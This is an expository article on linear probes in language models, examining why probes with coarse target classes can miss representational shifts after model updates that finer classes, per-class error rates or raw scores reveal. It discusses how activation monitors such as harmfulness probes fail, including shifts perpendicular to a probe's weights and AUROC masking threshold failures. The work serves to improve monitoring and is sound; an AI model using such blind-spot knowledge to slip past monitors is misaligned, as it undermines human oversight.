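# Coarse and Fine Target Classes in Probing: When a Probe Can Detect a Change in a Model's Representations

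## What a probe measures and what counts as a shift

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal state, without changing the network. In a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech, whether a statement is true, or whether a user's request is harmful. Probes began as a research tool and are now also used for safety, because they need little compute and can detect properties that aren't evident from the model's output. People who use them for safety often want to know whether something inside the model has changed, for instance after an update. How much they can learn from a probe depends on its target classes, the labels it was trained to distinguish. A probe that separates two very different kinds of input may still do so almost perfectly after the network's internal state changes a lot.

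### Activations and linear probes

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives the arithmetic for the transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector it received. One comes from an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and the other from a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Most of the studies discussed here use "activations" to mean its value at a given layer and position. Among the models examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*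 (Tsatsos, 2026), these vectors range from 3,584 numbers per token in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest.

A linear probe takes such a vector, *h*, and computes a raw score, or logit, zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ for each target class *k*, where wₖ is a weight vector and bₖ is an offset. The softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two classes, a single logit *z* is enough, and the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), gives the probability of the positive class. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the labelled examples, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. This problem is convex for a linear probe, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

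Both the method and the name "probe" go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once without affecting what they measure. Working with image classifiers, they tested how well a linear classifier at each layer could predict the network's output classes. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the earlier practice of training classifiers on learned representations to two 2015 studies of word vectors. Alain and Bengio also pointed out that a probe doesn't have to predict the labels the network was trained on. One can attach a probe to any part of the network and test whether that part holds information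 about some other factor, which is specified by the choice of target classes.

A high score shows that this kind of classifier can extract the property from these activations on this dataset. It does not show that the network uses the property, as Belinkov stresses. A flexible probe may also score well by memorising its training labels, which is why researchers also run control tasks with random labels. A low score is ambiguous too, since the information may be missing or may be in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

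### Accuracy, AUROC and margin

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold, usually z = 0 for a two-class probe. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on how the examples are ranked, so it needs no threshold. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The margin, z / ‖w‖, is the signed distance of an activation from the probe's decision boundary, where the sign indicates the side it falls on.

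A probe's scores can shift without changing its accuracy or AUROC. Suppose a probe gives every harmful request a logit of 8 and every harmless one a logit of −8. If an update moves these scores to 3 and −3, accuracy is still 100% and AUROC is still 1, although the gap between the classes has shrunk from 16 to 6. If the update instead lowers every original score by 10, harmful requests score −2 and harmless ones −18. AUROC is still 1 because the ranking is unchanged, but a monitor with its threshold at zero misses every harmful request.

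In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset). At the last token before the model's answer, a harmfulness probe from the original model kept an AUROC of at least 0.981 in every version. But in the versions that had become more likely to comply with harmful requests, the probe missed a median of 39% of those requests at its original threshold. Whether the probe still works therefore depends on whether it is judged by its AUROC or by how many harmful requests it misses at that threshold.

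### Representational shift

A representational shift is a change in a model's activations for comparable inputs. Giving the model the same request before and after an update makes the inputs comparable, so any difference in the activations comes from the model. If a researcher instead records activations while each version writes its own reply, the texts also differ, and some of the difference in activations may only reflect the different words.

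Researchers look for such shifts in three places. One is between checkpoints, the snapshots of a model saved during training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) follows a one-billion-parameter model through 37 checkpoints. A probe for morally loaded sentences reached about 95% accuracy by training step 4,000 and stayed near that level for the remaining 32,000 steps, although the representation kept changing.

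A shift can also occur between a model and a version derived from it, and its size varies widely. Tsatsos measured the cosine similarity between the activations of a base model and those of its successors on the same prompts, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. Successors trained on the written-out reasoning of a stronger model scored between 0.79 and 0.96. Some checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 0.9998 or higher, and Tsatsos dropped them because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a change.

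Activations can also shift within a single conversation, while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in activation space that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. Answers to basic science questions stayed in roughly the same places along this direction, but for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", the answers that had scored as factual at the start now scored as non-factual, and vice versa.

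When a model starts to answer the same input differently, something in its computation must have changed, though not necessarily at the layer and position that a probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares what base models and their post-trained versions represent about a text's authorship (post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). Probe results on the text's own tokens changed little. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, probes decoded authorship less well after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts.

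### Frozen and refit probes

A researcher with two versions of a model can use a frozen probe, which is trained on the first version and applied unchanged to the second, or a refit probe, which is trained afresh on the second version's activations. *Represented but misread* relied on refit probes for its result at the final position. Cao and colleagues froze theirs because they wanted to know whether the original model's readout still worked after fine-tuning. Refitting would have shown only that the information was still present somewhere in the fine-tuned model.

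The frozen probe is the relevant case for anyone running an activation monitor (a detector that reads activations while the model is in use), because it is the probe already installed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) formalizes the problem as whether a probe trained on the activations of a model *M* at some layer remains accurate on the activations of the updated model *M′* at the same layer. This only makes sense if both versions share an architecture, so that layer 20 in one corresponds to layer 20 in the other.

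A frozen probe has to keep its preprocessing fixed as well as its weights. Many probes first standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its spread. Cao and colleagues froze these averages and spreads too, as did Tsatsos. Recomputing them on the new model would partly refit the probe and cancel any displacement common to all inputs.

The accuracy gap between a frozen probe and a refitted one can show how much of the frozen probe's loss comes from its being out of date. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714 in accuracy, and one refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so being out of date accounted for roughly half of the frozen probe's loss. The refitted probe's figure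 is less certain than the frozen probe's because another analysis in the same paper shows no clear trend for refitted probes.

### Two senses of granularity

Consider a model that receives 100 risky requests, and sort its replies into four kinds. The counts below are invented.

| Kind of reply | Coarse label | Before update | After update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | refuse | 80 | 30 |
| Refusal with some help | refuse | 10 | 60 |
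| Compliance with a caveat | comply | 5 | 5 |
| Full compliance | comply | 5 | 5 |

After the update, flat refusals fell by 50 and refusals with some help rose by 50, so the total number of refusals stayed at 90. The two label sets are nested, meaning that each coarse class is a union of fine ones, and all of the change took place inside a single coarse class.

Granularity is how finely the target classes divide the inputs, and there are two ways to increase it. The first is to use more classes, as when a probe is trained to distinguish all four kinds of reply instead of two. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, compares 28 emotion labels with a grouping into four sentiments.

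The other way is to keep two classes but choose cases that are more alike, such as flat refusals and refusals that offer some help. For example, XSTest, a prompt collection that Tsatsos used, pairs harmless and harmful requests that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Reblitz-Richardson used even closer cases, with sentences about someone who lied to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him.

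Real labelling schemes resemble the four-reply example. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) sorted six leading models' replies to requests with a mildly objectionable slant into six classes: flat refusal, refusal with an alternative, partial compliance, compliance with disavowal, full compliance, and replies that derail into asking for clarification. Researchers can choose where to divide such a list into coarse classes. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, used five kinds of reply and counted only full compliance as compliance, which groups partial compliance with the refusals. The coding rules of *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) have a separate label for replies that deliver a recognisable part of the requested task. If a model moved from refusing to partly answering, its coarse label would stay the same under the first study's scheme but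 change under the second's.

Finer labels can also be less reliable, which makes a probe trained on them less reliable too. In another part of Jalal-Kamali's study, language models judged how other models responded when told to keep ethical considerations out of their reasoning. The judges' agreement on whether a reply resisted or complied was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement was 0.81 when distinguishing two kinds of resistance, but only 0.41 when distinguishing three kinds of compliance.

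A probe with fine classes may register a shift without losing any accuracy. If it sorts the replies in the table perfectly before and after the update, its accuracy is 100% each time, but the predicted share of flat refusals falls from 80 to 30. Someone who logs only the accuracy would miss this change even with the right classes.

### How a probe can miss a shift

The claim to examine is that a probe with more numerous or more closely spaced target classes can detect representational shifts that a probe with a few widely separated classes misses. It cannot hold in every case. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) replaced a general probe for moral content with six narrower ones, for themes such as care, authority and loyalty, and all six reached 100% accuracy at their best layer. The test sets had only 8 to 16 examples per theme, so the true accuracies could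 be well below that. Each narrower probe covered a smaller topic, but telling moral from neutral sentences within that topic was as easy as before.

A probe can miss a shift because its score is saturated, meaning so near its maximum that further change in the activations barely alters it. A refuse-or-comply probe might give flat refusals a 99.9% probability of "refuse" and partly helpful ones 99%, classifying both as refusals by a wide margin. A probe trained to distinguish those two kinds of reply has its decision boundary between them, so the same shift can move an activation across that boundary.

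The shift may also lie in a direction that the probe does not measure. A two-class probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the weight vector *w*, so movement perpendicular to *w* leaves the score unchanged. In a space of several thousand dimensions, an activation can move in many such directions. A probe with more classes has more weight vectors and can detect some of these shifts, provided they run along one of those vectors.

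Finally, refitting a probe can hide the shift, because a probe trained on the new activations adjusts its weights to the classes' new positions and its score recovers. Using finer classes does not solve this on its own. The researcher must also freeze the probe or compare the old and new directions as well as the scores. When Tsatsos recomputed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each successor model, it had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The turn had little effect even on the frozen probes, whose AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027.

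## How distance from the decision boundary sets a probe's sensitivity

### When a decision flips

Let s(h) = w·h + b be the score that a frozen two-class probe, with its threshold at zero, gives an activation *h*. Suppose an update shifts the activation by a vector *d*. Because the score is linear, the new score is

s(h + d) = s(h) + w·d

The decision flips only if the score changes sign, which requires w·d to have the opposite sign to s(h) and a larger magnitude. For example, a request that scored 8 keeps its label unless a shift lowers its score by more than 8. Raising its score by any amount leaves the label unchanged.

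Dividing both quantities by ‖w‖ turns this into a comparison of distances. The shift has to move the activation towards the boundary by more than its margin, and only the part of *d* along *w* counts. In a space of *n* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. So in a model with 3,584 numbers per token, a shift in a random direction typically moves an activation towards or away from the boundary by about a sixtieth of the shift's length. Training doesn't shift activations in random directions, and a real update may line up with *w* much better, but a large shift in the activations still doesn't guarantee a large change in the score.

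When every activation moves by the same *d*, the probe's decision flips for examples whose old scores lay between 0 and −w·d. These examples lie in a band along one side of the boundary, |w·d| / ‖w‖ wide. The share of decisions that flip is the share of examples in this band. For a small shift, that is roughly the band's width times the density of examples at the boundary.

Widely separated classes leave the region near the decision boundary almost empty. If a class is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 1, its density at a distance *m* from the average is proportional to exp(−m²/2). The density at a boundary 1 unit from the average is therefore about 55 times (e⁴) the density at a boundary 3 units away. A wide margin thus makes the probe's decisions a poor detector of small shifts, although it is useful for other purposes. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) prove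 in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that a wide margin improves a linear probe's estimate of the information in the activations. Reblitz-Richardson uses a probe's tolerance of random noise as a sign of a wide margin.

### Shifts that change no decision at any size

A probe with K classes picks the class with the largest logit, so its decisions depend only on the differences between logits. For classes *j* and *k*, the difference is (wⱼ − wₖ)·h + (bⱼ − bₖ), and shifting h by d changes it by (wⱼ − wₖ)·d. Each weight difference is a linear combination of the K−1 vectors w₂ − w₁ up to w_K − w₁. For example, w₃ − w₂ equals (w₃ − w₁) − (w₂ − w₁). The weight differences therefore span at most K−1 dimensions.

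If *d* is perpendicular to that subspace, it shifts all K logits by the same amount, so no decision changes, however long *d* is. The softmax probabilities don't change either, because the common factor cancels. Logging the raw logits does not reliably detect *d*, because the cross-entropy does not determine this common shift. Adding the same vector to every wₖ can change the shift but leaves every probability the same.

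A two-class probe thus covers one dimension, and a probe with the 28 emotion labels mentioned earlier covers at most 27, which is under 1% of a space with 3,584 dimensions. A probe with K classes can also cover fewer than K−1 dimensions. If the classes differ by degree along a single axis, all the weight differences point along that axis, so adding classes adds boundaries but no new directions.

### A worked example on one axis

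Suppose the four kinds of reply from the earlier table lie on a single axis and are equally common. Their scores average −5 for flat refusals, −3 for refusals with some help, 3 for compliance with a caveat and 5 for full compliance. Each kind is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The coarse probe has one boundary, at 0. The fine probe has three, at −4, 0 and 4, each halfway between neighbouring averages, which is the best place for them here. An update then raises every reply's score by 1, towards compliance.

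Before the update, the coarse probe classifies 99.93% of replies correctly, because even the two kinds nearest its boundary are 3 standard deviations away. After the update, refusals with some help average −2, and the probe gets 97.7% of them right. It gets more than 99.99% of the other three kinds right, so overall accuracy falls only to 99.43%.

The fine probe starts at 84.07% accuracy because the average reply of each kind is only 1 unit from the nearest boundary. The update moves the average flat refusal onto the boundary at −4 and the average compliance with a caveat onto the boundary at 4, so the probe now classifies only half of each kind correctly. The other two kinds become easier to classify, at 95.4% and 97.7%, so overall accuracy drops only to 73.29%.

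Whether a researcher can detect these drops depends on sampling error. If the researcher tests 1,000 replies before the update and a fresh 1,000 after it, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.25 percentage points for the coarse probe and 1.82 for the fine one. The table gives each change in standard errors, along with three other measures.

| Measure | Needs true labels? | Before | After | Change in standard errors |
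|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse accuracy | yes | 99.93% | 99.43% | 2.0 |
| Fine accuracy | yes | 84.07% | 73.29% | 5.9 |
| Mean score, relative to each class's old average | yes | 0 | 1 | 22.4 |
| Mean score over all replies | no | 0 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Share of replies that the fine probe labels as flat refusal or caveated compliance | no | 50.0% | 26.7% | 11.0 |

The coarse drop is borderline and the fine drop is unmistakable, but the mean score within each class shows the change far more clearly than either. A threshold records only which side of the boundary each score falls on, not its distance from the boundary. Adding boundaries at −4 and 4 recovers some of that distance information, but the continuous score retains all of it. So on a single axis, someone who has the coarse probe's scores and the fine labels doesn't need a fine probe.

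Without the labels, the fine classes detect the shift better than the mean score does. The mean over all replies is much noisier because it also varies with how many replies of each kind are in the sample, so the shift is only 5.3 standard errors. The fine probe's predicted labels remove most of that variation. In each half of the axis, the update moves replies from the lower class to the upper one, and the combined share of the two lower classes falls by 11 standard errors. A continuous score can therefore be more sensitive than finer classes, but this depends on how the researcher summarises it.

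Testing the same 1,000 replies both times would make every measure more sensitive. The researcher could then count the individual decisions that changed, about 6 for the coarse probe and 244 for the fine one. Comparing scores would be more sensitive still, because in this idealised example every score rises by exactly 1, so a single reply would be enough to detect the shift. In a real model the shift varies from input to input, which limits the precision.

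### Changes that accuracy and AUROC cancel out

Fine accuracy also understates small shifts. If flat refusals and refusals with some help both move right by a small amount δ, some flat refusals cross the boundary between the two classes and become errors. Some refusals with help that were on the wrong side also cross it and become correct. The number that cross from each class is proportional to that class's density at the boundary. When the classes are equally common, the most accurate boundary is where these densities are equal, since otherwise moving it would improve accuracy. The new errors and corrections then cancel, leaving only a change in accuracy proportional to δ².

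When two normal classes with standard deviation 1, each averaging a distance *m* from the boundary, shift by a small amount δ in the same direction, their error rates change by about φ(m)δ in opposite directions, where φ is the standard normal density. Accuracy falls by only about ½mφ(m)δ². In the worked example, a shift of 0.1 lowers fine accuracy from 84.07% to 83.94%, a change few test sets could detect. Accuracy on flat refusals falls by 2.5 points, while accuracy on refusals with some help rises by 2.2. Researchers will therefore detect small common shifts much sooner if they record each class's error rate rather than only the average. Cao and colleagues' figure for missed harmful requests is an error rate for a single class.

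A shift common to all examples does not change AUROC, even with fine classes, because adding w·d to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example, a probe that separates flat refusals from refusals with some help has an AUROC of 0.92 both before and after the shift, while its accuracy at the old threshold falls from 84% to 74%. Switching to finer classes therefore does not help a researcher detect a common shift if they still measure it with AUROC.

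Refitting cancels a common shift d for the same reason. If the probe keeps its old weights and changes its offset to b − w·d, every shifted activation gets exactly the score it had before, so a refit probe can return to its old accuracy and cross-entropy. With more than two classes, each class's offset becomes bₖ − wₖ·d.

None of this applies when the classes move differently. Suppose only the flat refusals move, by +2, to exactly where the refusals with some help are. The AUROC between those two kinds falls from 0.92 to 0.5, and fine accuracy falls to 67%. Refitting cannot restore fine accuracy, because the two kinds are now indistinguishable on this axis. Coarse accuracy falls by 0.03 points.

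### When the fine distinction lies on a second axis

In the one-axis example, the coarse score contained all the information the fine probe used. This is no longer true if the fine distinction has its own axis. Suppose the first axis separates refusal from compliance, with averages of −4 and 4, and a second axis separates the two kinds within each, with averages of −1 and 1. The standard deviation is again 1 on both axes, and the axes are uncorrelated.

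The best coarse probe has weights (1, 0), and an update that moves every reply by +1 along the second axis is the vector (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, so every reply keeps the same coarse score and coarse accuracy stays at 99.997%. Reading the coarse score as a continuous value therefore doesn't help either. The fine probe's accuracy falls from 84.1% to 73.9%, or 5.7 standard errors with 1,000 fresh replies each time, because the finer classes supply a direction that the coarse probe lacks. Using the fine probe's score along the second axis without thresholding it brings the figure back to 22 standard errors.

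The coarse probe's insensitivity depends on the noise as well as on the class averages. If the variation within each kind of reply is correlated between the two axes, the best coarse probe also gives the second axis some weight, which subtracts noise from the first. With a correlation of 0.5, the most accurate weights are about (1, −0.3), so a shift of +1 along the second axis changes the coarse score about as much as a shift of −0.3 along the first. The coarse score may therefore respond to both distinctions even when they look perpendicular in a comparison of class averages.

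### Do categories and subcategories lie at right angles?

Whether real models resemble the one-axis or the two-axis example is an empirical question, but one theory favours the two-axis example. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that differences within a category lie at right angles to the category's direction. They studied the last step of a language model, where each vocabulary token has an "unembedding" vector whose dot product with the final activation gives that token's logit.

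Their argument starts from what a direction for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to the activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammals and birds. That is possible only if every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, so that "cat" counts as exactly as much of an animal as "dog". The difference between a bird word and a mammal word then has a dot product of zero with the animal vector. Their theorem states the corresponding relations between concept vectors, which they write as ℓ:

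- ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal)
- ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

The theorem applies to ideal vectors, and Park and colleagues expect trained models to satisfy it only approximately. The first relation is the two-axis example in another form. If a coarse probe's weights point along ℓ(animal) and an update shifts activations from mammal towards bird, then w·d = 0.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, Google's small open model, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. When projected onto their concept's vector, held-out words fell close to the predicted value, while random words fell close to zero. Adding the vector for a contrast between two parent categories substantially changed the odds between those categories' words but did not change the odds between words from two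 subcategories.

A critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that such right angles would appear anyway. Park and colleagues first apply a whitening transformation, which rescales the unembeddings to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. In a space with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening makes all the token vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy then satisfies the theorem. For example, if a, b and c are perpendicular token vectors of length 1, and we declare them a category with the vector (a + b + c)/3, that vector has a dot product of zero with both a − b and a − (a + b + c)/3. (The critique uses the sum of the three vectors instead of their average, which makes the second relation fail.) Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, but random directions in such a space are already close to perpendicular,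 with a typical cosine of 0.02. The critique shows similar plots for nonsense categories and for untrained unembeddings.

Park replied with new baselines. When he paired each concept with a random parent, the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was well away from zero. If two unrelated vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between the first and the second minus the first is −0.71, so high dimension alone predicts the first relation in the list above but not the second. Park also shuffled the unembeddings among the words, and the second relation survived because every child's words were still among its parent's words. When he estimated the child and parent vectors from separate sets of words, only the real unembeddings kept the right angle. This is good evidence that the parent-child relation reflects meaning, though the first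 relation could still be due in large part to high dimension.

This dispute matters less than it might seem for a coarse probe, because a shift perpendicular to *w* leaves the score unchanged whether the right angle comes from the meaning of the categories or from the number of dimensions.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, later found evidence of a simpler origin. In Gemma-2B, they found near but not exact right angles between parents and child-parent differences. They found the same pattern in vectors built only from a formula for how often words appear together, given their distance in WordNet. They also proved that, for an idealised tree of concepts, the directions of greatest variance separate the broad branches first and the finer ones later. In a small tree of organisms, one direction separates plants from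 animals, and further directions separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma's unembeddings largely follow this order. If activations in the middle layers did too, finer classes would differ from coarse ones in both of the ways described above, by using new directions and by lying closer together along them.

Most probes read those middle layers, for which there is less evidence. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents a tool for breaking activations into component directions. The tool favours perpendicular directions across levels of a hierarchy and allows overlap within a level, so it assumes the geometry more than it tests it. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied the intermediate layers of four models, using names such as "Babe Ruth" that span several tokens. They could read a concept's parent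 from its activation with an average accuracy of 0.74 to 0.84, depending on the model, against less than 0.02 when they shuffled the parents. They did not measure the angles. When they edited activations to change only the immediate parent, the models' predictions about higher levels sometimes stayed the same, as they should, and sometimes changed, depending on the model and the subject.

The clearest failure comes from mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include others. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, computed a vector for each of 97 mathematical structures by averaging middle-layer activations over texts about it. With these vectors, texts about a structure scored no higher on the broader structures that include it than on unrelated ones at the same distance. When Gangloff used Park and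 colleagues' estimator, the parent vectors were not at right angles to the child-parent differences. Yet the models did represent inclusion, since a probe trained on statements of the form "x is a c" separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one.

The geometry of Gemma's vocabulary is therefore weak evidence about the angles at a monitor's own layer, but a researcher can measure those directly. A natural candidate for the direction of a subtle shift is the difference between the average activations of two fine classes. Dividing its dot product with *w* by the standard deviation of the coarse score within a class gives how many standard deviations the coarse score would move if one class turned into the other. This number is 2 in the one-axis example and 0 in the two-axis example.

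## How much information a set of classes can reveal

Whether a probe responds to a shift depends on where the classes lie in activation space, but some limits from information theory hold wherever they lie. These limits start with the entropy of the labels, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about an example's label before anyone looks at its activations. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. In general, K classes have at most log₂ K bits, so the 28 emotion labels mentioned earlier have at most 4.8.

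The mutual information between the activations *A* and the labels *Y* is the uncertainty that the activations remove:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the activations are known. It is never negative, so I(A; Y) cannot exceed H(Y). A refuse-or-comply probe on balanced data can therefore extract at most 1 bit. If it already extracts 0.99 bits, an update that makes refusal and compliance easier to tell apart can add at most 0.01 bits. The cap doesn't hide losses, because an update that pushes the two classes together can reduce the figure to zero, delayed only by the wide margin between them.

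The cap is lower when some classes are rarer than others. In the invented table of 100 replies from the first section, 90 are refusals both before and after the update, so the entropy of the coarse labels stays at 0.47 bits. The entropy of the four fine labels rises from 1.02 to 1.40 bits because flat refusals no longer dominate. A perfect fine probe would therefore measure more information after the update, even if the model represented each kind of reply exactly as before. A researcher comparing two representations has to keep the mix of labels the same.

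### What a probe estimates

A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. As Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, explain, a probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples equals H(Y | A) plus a penalty for the mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ I(A; Y)

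A better probe gives a tighter bound, which is why they recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex.

However, the true mutual information is a poor way to detect an update. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a mild assumption for long vectors of real numbers. The activations then identify the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about any of its properties as the sentence itself. If the updated model also produces different activations for every sentence, this mutual information does not change, whether the labels are coarse or fine.

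An update can change how much of this information a linear probe can extract. *InfoTaxa* (2026), a study of fine-grained image categories, measures the information that a chosen type of probe can extract as label entropy minus held-out cross-entropy, and computes it separately at each level of a taxonomy.

### Why finer labels allow a higher score

With nested labels, the fine label *F* determines the coarse label *C*. The data-processing inequality states that applying a function to a variable can never make it more informative, so

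I(A; C) ≤ I(A; F)

Pimentel and colleagues use the inequality for functions of the activations. Mutual information is symmetric, so it holds equally for functions of the labels. The chain rule gives the exact difference:

I(A; F) = I(A; C) + I(A; F | C)

The last term is what the activations reveal about the fine class to someone who already knows the coarse one.

The same ordering holds for the information a linear probe can extract. We can build a fine probe from the best coarse probe by giving each fine class the weights and offset of its coarse class, then adding the logarithm of the fine class's share of its coarse class to the offset. This fine probe gives the coarse classes the same probabilities and splits each one in proportion to those shares. Its cross-entropy is higher by H(F | C), but the label entropy is higher by the same amount, so the two probes extract equal information.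 The best fine probe therefore extracts at least as much information as the best coarse probe.

A classifier trained on fine classes can do better on the coarse task than one trained on coarse classes. The 2025 paper *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* describes training an image classifier on fine labels and then summing its probabilities within each coarse class. This can help a linear probe when, for example, compliance lies between two kinds of refusal on one axis. A two-class probe has only one boundary, so it cannot separate compliance from both kinds of refusal. A three-class probe can, and adding its two refusal probabilities gives the right coarse answer.

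These results apply to the best possible probes. A fine probe has more weights to learn and fewer examples per class, so with limited data it may recover less information than the coarse one.

### How a constant total can hide a change

The fine total is a sum, so one part can rise while the other falls. In the two-axis example, the averages for refusal and compliance are at −4 and 4 on the first axis, and the two kinds within each are at −1 and 1 on the second. The activations carry almost exactly 1 bit about the coarse class and 0.49 bits about the fine class within it. If an update swaps the spacings, so that refusal and compliance are at −1 and 1 and the kinds within each are at −4 and 4, the parts become 0.49 and 1 bit, and the total stays at 1.49 bits.

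The fine probe's accuracy is 84.1% both before and after the update, even if the researcher freezes the probe. Before the update it mostly confuses two kinds of refusal or two kinds of compliance, whereas afterwards it mostly confuses refusal with compliance. The coarse probe's accuracy falls from almost 100% to 84.1%, so in this case it detects a change that doesn't affect the fine probe's overall accuracy.

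A researcher can avoid this by splitting the fine probe's cross-entropy. If q(f) is the probability the probe gives to the correct fine class and q(c) is the sum of its probabilities within the correct coarse class, then

−log q(f) = −log q(c) − log [q(f) / q(c)]

Averaging the two terms separately shows whether the probe has become worse at the coarse distinction or at the finer one. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead compares a probe given only baseline information with one given both the baseline and the activations. If the baseline is the coarse label, the difference between the two probes' cross-entropies estimates I(A; F | C).

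### Why cross-entropy can move when accuracy cannot

Accuracy places only loose limits on a probe's information estimate. For a probe with K classes and accuracy *a*, Choi and colleagues prove that the estimate Î satisfies

H(Y) − a log K + (1 − a) log ε < Î < H(Y) − (1 − a) log 2

where ε is a lower limit on the probability that the probe gives to a correct label. The bounds follow from two facts. When the probe is right, the correct label's probability is above 1/K, since it is the largest of K probabilities. When it is wrong, the correct label's probability is below 1/2.

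With two balanced classes and perfect accuracy, the estimated information can be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit, because a prediction counts as correct whether the probe gives the right label a probability of 50.1% or 99.9%. At 95% accuracy, if the probe gives no label a probability below ε = 0.001, the range is −0.45 to 0.95 bits. Choi and colleagues consider the extremes unlikely in practice, and in their speech experiments accuracy was a good stand-in for information.

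Another of their theorems shows that if a linear probe separates two balanced classes perfectly with margin *d*, its information estimate is within e^(−d) nats of the true value (a nat is 1.44 bits). The correct label's logit then exceeds the other label's by more than *d*, so the cross-entropy on every example is below log(1 + e^(−d)), which is less than e^(−d). The true information is log 2 nats, or 1 bit, so the estimate's error equals the cross-entropy.

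In the first section's example, an update moves the logits from ±8 to ±3 without reducing accuracy, but the information estimate falls from 0.9995 to 0.93 bits. Cross-entropy depends on how confident the probe is in each correct answer, so it can still change when the probe makes no errors.

A frozen probe's estimate can fall even when the activations have lost no information. For example, if the update lowers every original score by 10, the estimate drops to −0.53 bits, which is worse than guessing from the label frequencies. A new offset alone would restore the estimate.

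The margin in this theorem is measured in logits, unlike the distance z / ‖w‖ used earlier, so multiplying the weights by 10 makes it 10 times as wide without changing the activations. Training also tends to scale up the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that when the classes are separable and nothing penalises large weights, no finite weights minimise the cross-entropy, so the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that as the weights grow, their direction converges very slowly to the one with the widest margin.

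A refit probe can therefore bring its training cross-entropy close to zero whether the classes are far apart or only just separable. Any remaining difference in cross-entropy between two refit probes may then reflect only which one trained for longer. To compare the probes, a researcher can apply the same penalty on large weights to both, or report the margin as a distance.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

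We may learn little about a model from a high information estimate if simple features of the input already predict the labels. Pimentel and colleagues compared how much information about a word's part of speech the language model BERT carries with how much the word alone carries. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, because the part of speech of most words is not very ambiguous.

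Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such comparisons into a scale. It uses R², the share of the variance in a numerical target *T* that a predictor explains. The floor is the best R² achievable from a chosen set of simple inputs *S*, and the ceiling is the best achievable from the full input *X*:

- floor = 1 − E[Var(T | S)] / Var(T)
- ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | X)] / Var(T)
- headroom = ceiling − floor
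- share recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / headroom

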